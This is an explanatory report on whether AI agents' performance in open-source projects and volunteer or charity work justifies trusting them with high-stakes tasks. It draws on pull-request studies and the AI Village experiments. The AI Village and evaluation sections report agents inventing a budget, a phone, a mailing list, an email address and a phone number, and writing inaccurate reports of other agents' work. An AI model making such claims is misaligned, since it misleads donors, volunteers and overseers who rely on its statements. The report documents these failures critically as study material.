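# Do AI agents' records in volunteer-run organizations show whether they can be trusted with high-stakes work?

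## What is the idea, and what must be true for it to work?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans several steps toward it and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a code repository (where programmers keep a program's source code online). If someone asks for help with a charity appeal, a chatbot returns a draft, while an agent might search the donor list, write two hundred letters, send them and file the replies. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* similarly describes agents as systems that act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt when inputs change. An agent's operator is the person or organization that sets it running and can stop it.

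Agents now do real work in charities, open-source software projects, Wikipedia and community groups. Sometimes the group invites them, and sometimes a stranger's agent joins uninvited. Some people think that if mistakes in these places do little damage, a long record of good work there might show that agents can be trusted with work where a mistake could kill people, lose money or break a critical system. For that to work, several things must be true at once.

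### Delegation and volunteer settings

Delegating a task to an agent means giving it the task and the permissions to carry it out, without approving each step. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority to execute tasks, and adds that users also hand over a good deal of authority over how the agent does them, because their instructions are vague. "Thank our donors," for example, doesn't specify which donors to thank, in what tone or from whose address. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as also assigning responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. This can be awkward in volunteer projects, because when an outsider sets an agent to work on one, the volunteers have to check work they didn't delegate.

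A volunteer setting is a charity, open-source project, wiki or community group in which unpaid people do much of the work or the checking. In an open-source project, anyone may read and reuse the code. Outsiders propose changes as pull requests to a maintainer, who decides whether to merge each one, send it back or reject it. Volunteers maintain the vast majority of open-source software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

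An open-source project isn't necessarily volunteer-run, because its license makes it open, whoever pays the programmers. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) examined three widely used AI toolkits: Google's TensorFlow, Hugging Face's Transformers and Meta's PyTorch, the last only up to 2022, when Meta gave it to a foundation. In all three, the host company made about 80% of commits (saved changes to the code) and outside companies made about 20%. Companies can also do much of the work on projects hosted by a neutral foundation. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research on OpenStack, a foundation-hosted family of cloud software, in which a tenth of the participating companies contributed 80% of the commits. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* lists Microsoft's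 code editor among the ten open-source projects that grew fastest by contributors in 2025.

A figure for how agents perform in open source may combine projects where salaried engineers review every change with projects where one hobbyist does so in their spare time. The first kind of project is a workplace, so evidence from it bears only indirectly on volunteer oversight.

### Stakes

The stakes of a task depend on severity (how bad a plausible mistake would be), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it, and how hard that would be) and reach (how many people or systems one mistake touches). Work is low-stakes when one or a few mistakes cannot do serious, irreversible harm. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano uses a similar definition, under which only average behavior over long periods matters.

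Texting a volunteer about Saturday's shift at a food bank is low-stakes work for an agent. If it gives the wrong hour, one person arrives early and the coordinator apologizes. Setting drug doses in an intensive care unit is high-stakes work. An overdose can kill a patient before a nurse notices, and the same fault may affect every pump the agent controls.

The stakes depend more on the task and the agent's permissions than on the organization. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. An agent may need only one extra permission to go from the first action to the second. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, graded five everyday tasks by privacy exposure, severity and reversibility. The low-stakes baseline was searching a folder for a tuition deadline. Emailing a professor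 counted as irreversible because the message can't be taken back and reflects on the student.

Volunteer work can therefore be high-stakes. Axios calls open-source software the foundation of the modern internet, so some very small changes to it can affect a great many systems. The stakes in charity work can be even higher. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) describes a cyberattack on the World Food Programme that exposed names, phone numbers and locations from roughly 600,000 households in Gaza. No agent caused that breach, and the World Food Programme is a UN agency with a paid staff. But the breach shows that aid organizations now adopting AI hold personal data, such as people's locations, that can't be made secret again once it leaks.

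### The proving-ground argument

The idea is that AI agents' good results in volunteer-run organizations justify some trust in them for high-stakes work. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction from partial arguments by advocates of gradual deployment, people who test agents, and writers on nonprofits. For the argument to work, five premises must be true.

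1. **Mistakes there are cheap.** An error costs a little time or embarrassment and somebody puts it right. The question that tests this is how agents have harmed people in volunteer communities, and whether the stakes were in fact low.
2. **The work is real and resembles work elsewhere.** Agents face live users, vague requests and broken tools, as they would in a hospital or a bank. Two bodies of evidence bear on this: how well agents' code holds up in open-source projects, and what happened when people gave agents charity and community work.
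3. **People see and record what happens.** A failure that nobody notices teaches nothing. This turns on how volunteers check agents' work and whether they can keep up, and on how people report agent failures and what the resulting logs can show.
4. **The recorded cases are representative.** The deployments that reach a study or a news story must look like the ones that do not. The test is to ask which deployments are missing from the evidence.
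5. **Performance and oversight carry over when the stakes rise.** An agent that does well with shift reminders, under a coordinator's eye, must also do well with harder work under other eyes. Here there are two questions, one about quantity (how much trouble-free work would justify high-stakes use) and one about kind (what changes when the stakes rise).

The test is acceptable to run if mistakes do little harm, and its results are useful if the conditions are realistic, the records are good and the cases are representative. Only the fifth premise justifies applying results from a food bank to an intensive care unit.

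Some of these premises also make others less likely to hold. The less harm a mistake does, the less reason anyone has to record it, so the first premise undercuts the third. The first also undercuts the fifth, because the more harmless the volunteer work is, the less it resembles high-stakes work and the weaker the case for transfer becomes.

### Who has argued for it, and against it

The general strategy is stated most plainly in business advice. Section's *How to manage the risk of AI agents* sorts tasks by "blast radius" (how much damage a mistake could do) and by whether the damage can be undone. It tells companies to begin where the worst case is a few minutes of rework. Where the damage would be small but permanent, it advises watching the agent and improving it "before you point it at anything bigger." AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, applies a similar idea to permissions. Every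 new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests, and may only read and list. As its score rises, it is allowed to write, then to execute and modify. At 91 points out of 100 it gets full access and is audited only afterwards. It must also meet a separate minimum for safety, so high scores on other measures cannot make up for a dangerous result.

Both schemes are modest versions of the fifth premise. An agent that moves up in either one stays inside one organization, with the same operator and the same monitoring at each level. Neither scheme implies that a good record on a wiki should count toward permissions at a power company.

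Writers on nonprofits mostly aim only to help a charity decide about its own use of AI. Hilborn Charity eNews' *Why Your Nonprofit Should Start Small with AI* recommends pilots as short as 8 to 16 weeks and likens them to a controlled experiment, though a pilot with no comparison group controls for very little. *Can AI Agents Actually Work for Nonprofits?*, an unsigned blog post that also promotes a vendor, suggests starting with volunteer shift reminders and rules out crisis support, where it expects agents to do active harm.

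Salesforce's marketing publication *Scaling Impact* calls the company's program for nonprofit agents a "powerful proving ground for innovation." Most of the benefits it lists are forecasts. One charity anticipates an 80% improvement in its coaches' efficiency, and a legal-aid group's agent is projected to save 4,000 staff hours a year. One figure describes past use, more than 1,000 sessions in the first week at the YMCA of San Diego County. It measures how often people used the agent, but a proving ground is meant to show how often the agent was right.

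Researchers who test agents in the open are more careful. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving agents a few long, messy tasks in live settings and reading the logs closely. It says standard benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can optimize for any task precise enough to score, and can understate it when an agent fails on something incidental such as a CAPTCHA. This in effect defends the second premise. The paper does not extend that defense to the fifth, because it says a success under favorable conditions shows what an agent can do but leaves open whether the agent is reliable in practice. The team behind the AI Village, a project that has set agents to tasks such as raising money for charity, takes the same view. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the project's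 results "existence proofs."

Critics raise a different kind of objection, which would stand even if all five premises were true. Rumman Chowdhury, in an argument summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), warns that "AI for Good" projects can exploit under-resourced communities as test grounds for unproven technology. Nhando points out that refugees who must hand over data to receive food cannot validly consent, because they have no real choice. The Stanford Social Innovation Review asks whether nonprofits' data and inner workings are worth more to AI companies than the gifts the companies give. These objections matter for the first premise because something "cheap" for one party may be a burden on another. For example, a volunteer loses an evening to a bad pull request, while the agent's operator loses almost nothing.

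### Three things that might transfer

Transfer is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. People who ask whether the volunteer evidence transfers tend to treat as one three things that each need their own evidence: a failure rate, the knowledge that a kind of failure exists, and a method of oversight.

**A failure rate** needs the most evidence. Reliability is how often an agent does a stated kind of task correctly under stated conditions, so calculating a failure rate requires a count of all attempts as well as the failures. The rate applies elsewhere only to the extent that the agent, tasks and conditions match. Even then, an average can mislead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of its measures of consistency is the average of (2p −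 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of successes when a task is run many times. Suppose one agent succeeds nine times in ten on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. The second agent's result on each task never varies, so its operator can learn which task not to give it.

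An average can also hide how severe an agent's violations are. To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1 for a high-severity one. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits high-severity violations in 1%. A hospital would need to tell these two agents apart, though an office that sends newsletters might not. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would similarly hide rare catastrophes.

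**The knowledge that a kind of failure exists** carries over to high-stakes work much more easily, since one well-documented case is enough. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review process. One run can't establish a failure rate, but it gives anyone who plans to let an agent fill in official forms, for a charity or a hospital, a reason to check for made-up details. The log must be good enough to establish that the agent made the error and not a person. A failure that volunteers have never reported may still occur, and a newer model may have stopped making the old mistakes and started making others.

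The third candidate is **a method of oversight**, meaning the way people notice, stop and correct what an agent does. The evidence has to show what share of errors the checkers catch, how long they take, and whether they still catch them when the volume doubles. The International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organization, found in early pilots that its AI systems met quality standards about 75% of the time, so staff had to review the answers before anyone could safely share them. That figure applies only to those systems and those questions, but another organization could copy the review step. It could also copy the rule the Committee adopted next, that a system should answer people directly only where it has proved reliable. Before relying on either, the organization would need to know how many of the bad answers the reviewers caught and whether its own work leaves time for a review.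 Much volunteer oversight corrects mistakes after they happen, as when a wiki editor restores an earlier version of a page, and that doesn't work where the first mistake can't be undone.

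## How well does agents' code hold up in open-source projects?

Open-source software is the volunteer setting with the most data on agents, because GitHub publicly records pull requests and their outcomes. Those records include successes as well as failures, so researchers can calculate failure rates. But they don't show whether the code was correct, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as whether a maintainer merged the change and whether anyone later undid or fixed it. By those measures, agents' code has held up about as well as people's, though somewhat better or worse depending on the agent, the project and the measure.

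### From issue to merge

A pull request often begins with an issue, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. In an example from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), someone assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes the code and opens a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer comments, and the agent changes the code again and replies. In many projects, automated tests also run on each version. Someone with permission then merges the request or closes it unmerged, though some requests stay open.

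According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), developers start OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor themselves, while Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, takes tasks through a chat program or a web page. The agents that developers start mostly submit work under the developer's own account, and that developer often belongs to the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. Of the comments on Claude Code requests, 43% concerned work submitted by an owner, member or collaborator of the project, compared with 1% for Copilot, which has its own account.

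Insiders can often merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow software, compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests that the same maintainers had reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Without approval, they merged 12% of the agents' requests and 61% of the people's. Of the human requests merged without approval, 88% were merged by their own authors. At the software company Airbyte, someone other than the author approved only 17 of 162 human requests, but 152 were merged.

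A merge therefore shows that someone with authority wanted the change, but not that anyone else checked it or that the agent finished it alone. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. In 15.4%, a reviewer had prompted revisions or written some of the code, and in 79.1% there was no visible feedback that led to changes. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of agents' requests, and none on 98.2% of those from Codex. People's requests often get no more attention. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found no explicit review on 75.3% of human requests, compared with 58.2% of agents'.

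A rejection shows only that the project didn't accept that version of the change. A pull request that is still open is neither a success nor a failure, but researchers must decide whether to count it, and their choice can change an acceptance rate by ten percentage points or more.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of the published figures come from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built by searching GitHub for marks that five agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches (separate working copies of the code) whose names begin with the agent's name. Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds a line that credits Claude as co-author. They found 932,791 pull requests, dating from late December 2024 to August 1, 2025, in 116,211 repositories.

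OpenAI launched Codex only in mid-May 2025, yet it accounts for 814,522 of the requests. Most studies use a smaller set of 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Codex also dominates that set, with about 65% of the requests, so results averaged across agents mostly reflect Codex.

The labels that identify agents' work are imperfect. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, inspected 325 merged requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent had written all the substantive code in 67.1% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had written all of it in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. The labels also miss agents that leave no mark on the request itself. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*,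 looked for traces inside individual commits and found 2.6 of these "silent" agent requests in their sample for every openly labeled one. Some of the work that other studies count as human is therefore probably agents' work, which would make a real difference between the two look smaller.

The share of AIDev's projects that volunteers run is unknown. The dataset lists details such as each project's license and programming language, but not who pays its contributors. The studies' examples include Microsoft's .NET Aspire and products from Mattermost and CrewAI, so a merge rate from AIDev covers company projects as well as any volunteer ones.

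### How often projects accept agents' work

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects between late February and April 2025. They matched these with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without it, going back as far as April 2024 to find enough. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. Among merged requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of the others needed no changes after the first submission, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, projects merged 46% of all submitted Claude Code requests without changes, compared with 53% of the others.

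Matching pull requests by author avoids comparing a skilled developer's agent with a novice's own code, but it doesn't make the tasks equivalent, because developers chose which work to give the agent. Of the pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified, 18.8% of those written with Claude Code involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. The rates also don't count mistakes that developers fixed before submitting, which they could do because Claude Code runs in their own editor or terminal.

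Developers or agents revised 214 of the merged Claude Code requests before the merge. The revisions fixed bugs in 102 of them, or about one in five of all merged requests. In one case, the agent's code treated failed file operations as warnings, and a revision turned them into errors that stop the program. Claude helped write the revisions in 41.1% of the revised requests.

Acceptance rates vary widely between agents. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran calculated the share of AIDev requests that projects merged for each agent and type of task, then averaged over the task types. Codex averaged 0.83, Cursor 0.67, Claude Code 0.66, Devin 0.55 and Copilot 0.45. Documentation had some of the highest rates for every agent, from 0.61 for Copilot to 0.92 for Codex. Changes meant to speed up software had some of the lowest, at 0.27 for Copilot and 0.68 for Codex. New features, the most common task, ranged from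 0.38 to 0.81. Because agents did well on documentation, where a mistake rarely breaks anything, their averages are limited evidence of how well they handle more consequential code.

Whether agents' pull requests are accepted more often than people's depends partly on how open requests are counted. Li and colleagues (2025) counted them as not accepted and reported that projects with at least 500 stars had accepted 65.3% of Codex's requests and 76.8% of people's. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, excluded open requests and used the later version of AIDev. They reported acceptance rates of 85.8% for Codex and 82.6% for people.

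Removing open requests explains only part of the reversal. Without them, Li and colleagues' figures give merge rates of about 75% for Codex and 83% for people, so people still lead. The later version also added agents' requests from projects with 100 to 500 stars, while its human requests still came from the more popular projects. In projects with at least 500 stars, maintainers merged about 71% of the closed Codex requests, based on Peralta and colleagues' counts. Codex's apparent lead over people is therefore based on comparing work sent to different sets of projects.

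### Why projects reject agents' work

Many rejections have little to do with bad code. Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected requests and found a clear technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and the remaining 33.1% had no clear reason. The true share of technical failures could therefore be anywhere from 35.7% to 68.8%, depending on how many of the unexplained cases were also technical failures.

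Other researchers classified rejections differently and got different results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that only 3% of 600 rejected pull requests had an incorrect implementation and 2% an incomplete one, though it counted failing tests separately. The most common pattern was that reviewers had abandoned the request. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 50 of Codex's 91 unmerged bug fixes to failed tests, but 27 of Devin's 50 to inactivity.

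Devin's figure partly reflects how the product works. Devin can close its own requests when nobody responds, and Nakashima and colleagues quote one that it closed after seven days of silence. A Devin request may therefore count as rejected because a volunteer was too busy to answer it within a week. An unanswered Codex request might stay open, and would then not count in any rate based on closed requests.

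Nakashima and colleagues sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Of these, 69.0% of the agents' requests and 62.4% of the people's had no stated reason for rejection. Seven reasons, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code, occurred only for agents, but the numbers are tiny. Size accounted for 1.5% of the agents' rejected requests. At that rate, only one or two of the 109 requests from people would have been rejected for size, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference.

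### What happens after the merge

Code that passes review can still fail later. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from agents and 4,027 from people in AIDev's 2,807 more popular repositories, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. To find reverts (commits that undo earlier changes), Kraishan took the file each request had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of reverting. By this measure, the revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code could not be distinguished from the human rate.

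This measure can count the revert of a different change to the same file, and it misses code that somebody rewrote without reverting it. The human requests also come from only 810 of the repositories, where agents opened 9,750 requests. Codex's revert rate covers 17,756 merged requests, so at least 8,000 of them must come from projects with no human requests in the comparison. If fewer people work on those projects, Codex's rate may be low partly because fewer people are there to revert anything.

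Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns that may or may not be exploitable, such as a password written directly into a program. Among the 8,933 requests with code in the three languages analyzed, 2.9% of agents' requests and 4.6% of people's contained at least one smell. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its median request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more code in which a smell could appear.

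Size also distorts Kraishan's figures for later changes. For every 100 lines in a request, the main file received a median of 0.5 further commits after Claude Code's requests and 5.3 after people's, about a tenfold difference. Multiplying each figure by the typical size of a request gives roughly two and a half commits per request for Claude Code and just under three for people. The per-line rates for Codex and Devin were at the human level.

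In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for repairs instead of reverts in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. They searched the 30 days after each merge for a pull request that fixed something in the same file. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether it fixed the merged change itself. Within the same observation period, 3.68% of agents' merges (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063) had such a fix. When agents and people were compared only within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within a week of the merge.

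The ranking of the agents changes with the measure:

| Who wrote the change | Merged, as a share of closed requests (Nakashima and colleagues) | Revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 55.5% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 55.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
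| People | 82.6% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

The human figure for fixes covers a slightly shorter period than the agents' figures, and Claude Code's is based on only 63 merges. Even so, Codex has the best record on merges and reverts and the worst on fixes. Developers who use Codex may prefer to fix a problem with another request rather than undo the original change. Codex itself opened 59.2% of the requests that fixed its merges. This habit could make an agent's code look less reliable when measured by fixes and more reliable when measured by reverts, even if the number of bugs were the same.

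To measure how long code lasts, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, recording when somebody first changed or deleted each line. When every request had equal weight, agents' lines were changed or deleted at 0.83 times the rate of people's lines in the same repositories. The advantage came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as people's. When every line had equal weight, a few enormous requests dominated and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

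How long a line of code lasts doesn't necessarily show whether it is correct, because people change good code to add features and leave bad code alone if nobody uses it. Of the commits that modified agents' code, 35.6% were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for people's code. These results are evidence against the fear that agents' code is disposable, but they don't show how much of it was wrong. Every follow-up measure depends on somebody noticing a problem, so code with an unnoticed bug counts as a success.

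### Why the comparisons disagree

The clearest demonstration is Barrak and colleagues' study of infrastructure code, the files that specify which servers, networks and permissions a cloud provider should set up. The study covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent agents' requests and 78.9% of people's. But within the same repositories, silent agents' requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's.

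Both results can be true because agents worked mostly in projects that accept more requests from everyone. People's requests succeeded 86.2% of the time in repositories where silent agents were active and 75.6% elsewhere. For example, suppose a lenient project merges 95% of people's requests and 91% of agents', while a strict one merges 60% and 56%. If agents send 90% of their requests to the lenient project and people send 50%, the overall acceptance rate is 87.5% for agents and 77.5% for people, even though agents have the lower rate in each project. Acceptance also varies with a project's history with agents, so an average across projects may not describe any single one.

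Merge rates also vary with how an agent's work is submitted. Within the same repositories, openly labeled agents trailed people by 10.4 points, a much larger gap than for silent agents. Projects merged 86.6% of the requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's commits, but 70.3% of those that Copilot opened itself. For Claude Code, the two routes hardly differed. Reviewers may be harsher on work they know is an agent's, or developers may discard Copilot's worst attempts before submitting anything under their own names. Barrak and colleagues can't separate explanations like these with their data.

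The mix of tasks also affects how agents compare with people. In Li and colleagues' 2025 data, documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's requests and 7.8% of people's, which helps Codex because projects accept documentation readily. Bug fixes made up 42.2% of Copilot's requests and 26.9% of people's, which probably hurts Copilot. Task mix doesn't explain every gap, though. In a filtered version of their sample, Barrak and colleagues found that openly labeled agents trailed people by 8.4 points, and adjusting for the type of change left the gap the same size.

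The study's most closely matched comparison paired 2,645 agent requests with human ones from the same repository and period, and found almost no difference in the code. At least one of six patterns that tend to waste cloud resources or make a setup hard to maintain appeared in 10.4% of the agents' requests and 10.3% of the people's. Agents can therefore match people on one measure of quality and still have their work accepted less often.

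### Which models the data cover

AIDev records which product made a pull request but not which AI model the product used, though the dates give a rough idea. The pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied come from the weeks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest model. OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025 with codex-1, a version of its o3 model. Studies by Kraishan, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab all followed code from pull requests opened before August 2025.

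Results can depend on the date even within those months. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found no difference over the whole period in how long Devin's code and people's code lasted, but among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's lasted longer. Devin may have improved, its tasks may have changed, or developers may have learned which tasks to give it.

In Barrak and colleagues' data, agents opened fewer than 100 infrastructure requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, so later models account for much of the total. The researchers measured acceptance and wasteful patterns but did not track what broke later. Hobby projects may also be scarce in the sample, because infrastructure code is work for people who run cloud systems. There is therefore evidence that projects accept much of the infrastructure code written by 2026 models, but no comparable measurement of how often volunteers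 later have to undo or repair it.

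## What happened when agents were given charity and community work?

The evidence on charity and community work comes from a few public experiments and from case studies published by charities and their suppliers, since there is no equivalent of GitHub's public record of pull requests. In the experiments, agents raised money, brought people together and built working websites, but people had to fix their basic mistakes, and the agents repeatedly made false statements to outsiders. The case studies contain more impressive numbers, but most are forecasts or come from the company that sells the system.

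### How AI Village works

AI Village is the fullest record of agents doing charity and community work. In April 2025, the nonprofit Sage gave four agents a computer each, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money as they could for charity. It has set new goals every few weeks since, and its AI Digest website publishes the chat, replays of the agents' sessions and summaries of their reasoning. Each agent has a Google account and uses its computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. By the end of 2025, according to Tekofsky, the project had assigned 16 goals to 19 models. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the project as an outside observer while it grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

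The models don't remember earlier sessions, so each agent keeps a file of notes. After every 40 actions it decides what to add, and when the file gets too long it writes a shorter version. Kozobarich found that agents tended to keep their conclusions through this process but lose the doubts attached to them. A guess could therefore be recorded as fact in an agent's notes, and other agents could copy it from the chat.

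Each model also has only one copy in the Village, with one set of notes. Tekofsky points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history.

### Two fundraisers that can't rank the models

In the first fundraiser, the agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as clearly the best performer. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. Other agents had more trouble. Reddit suspended o1's account for being a bot, GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons nobody could work out, and GPT-4.1 wrote incorrect reports of what the other agents had done. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up the address for a thank-you email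 to donors, and a person had to tell it that troubleshooting would not get the email delivered.

Visitors could talk to the agents in the group chat throughout. Some helped, and others distracted them with cat videos and requests for a Warsaw itinerary. Donations came mainly from people following the agents' progress, according to *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026).

A year later, the project set newer models a similar goal for a similar number of hours. They built a 29-page campaign site, videos and games, but raised only $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. It would be easy to conclude that the newer models were worse fundraisers, but a great deal else had changed:

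| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, later replaced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joining late |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
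| Group chat | Open to visitors | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | No approval needed | Only with a staff member's approval |
| Twitter following | Hundreds | About ten |
| Audience for most of the promotion | People | Other AI agents |
| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | Second |

Most of these differences are confounders, meaning they also affect the result, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the agents themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every donor gives $50. In the first year, 4,000 people see the campaign and 1% of them give, for a total of $2,000. In the second year, better agents persuade 2%, but only 500 people see the campaign, so the total falls to $500. It would also fall to $500 if 2,000 people saw the second campaign and only 0.5% gave, so nobody could tell from the totals alone whether the agents had become twice as persuasive or half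 as persuasive.

Chance could also have changed the order, because with so few donors, one more gift of $1,475 would have put 2026 ahead. The 2026 agents also worked from the wrong target for weeks. They had mistaken $232, a figure on one of the old campaign pages, for the previous year's total, and were celebrating having beaten it when a staff member corrected them. A fair test would run older and newer models in the same weeks, with the same charity, rules and access to the public, and repeat the comparison several times.

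The 2026 fundraiser is more useful as evidence of how oversight can slow agents down. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the agents, reported that several requests to contact people were still waiting for review. The tool for submitting requests had also failed on its first day and lost every request. The approval rule protected strangers from spam, but it slowed the agents' outreach, which is what brings in donations. Kozobarich adds that the agents also hindered themselves by putting more effort into proving that their donation links were trustworthy than into reaching potential donors.

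The agents still got human help after the chat closed. A supporter with the username Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, contrary to what it had assumed, and reported broken links in the video descriptions. The supporter also objected that the campaign's thank-you letter generator was misleading, because the letters weren't personal and didn't come from the agents.

### Bringing people to a park

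After the first fundraiser, the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. Twenty-three people gathered in San Francisco's Dolores Park on June 18, 2025, heard the story and voted on how it should continue. The agents had written the story, made the slides, sign-up form and website, and publicized the event. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* also describes how much of the work people did.

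OpenAI's o3 led the search for a venue because it claimed to have a budget and a phone, both of which it had made up. In 26 days it emailed one venue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with another, but that venue cost $7,500 and the agents had no money. Around day 20, staff told the agents to stop looking and pick a park.

Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Staff supplied someone to livestream the event, and a volunteer who answered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's request on Twitter ran it on the day. Another person noticed that the sign-up form didn't work.

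Later models made fewer of these mistakes. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, had not shown o3's habits of inventing resources or abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets. But agents including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still needed a lot of help in February 2026, when they had five days to adopt a park and get it cleaned.

According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, the agents used public complaints about litter to choose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They got 13 sign-ups, ten for the Bronx and three for San Francisco. The agents postponed the San Francisco cleanup because the city's parks department asked for three to four weeks' notice.

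On the fourth day, Gemini 3 Pro discovered that all the Devoe Park documents gave the address of a different park three miles away. The agents had copied the wrong address into dozens of files and had to correct each one. On the last day they also had to fix a calendar file that was showing the wrong date again. Gemini 3 Pro caught the address error before anyone traveled, and at worst it would have wasted a morning. An ambulance service would have less time to catch a wrong address that had spread through all its documents.

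The agents' formal requests for human helpers got no replies. One outside volunteer, bearsharktopus-dev, did much of the outreach. This volunteer publicized the project on Tumblr, put together a group of four for the Bronx, and cleaned a park in Philadelphia without being asked. The agents deserve some credit, because their articles inspired the Philadelphia cleanup and one San Francisco volunteer gave an article as the reason for signing up. But a project that depends on one enthusiastic volunteer may go very differently the next time.

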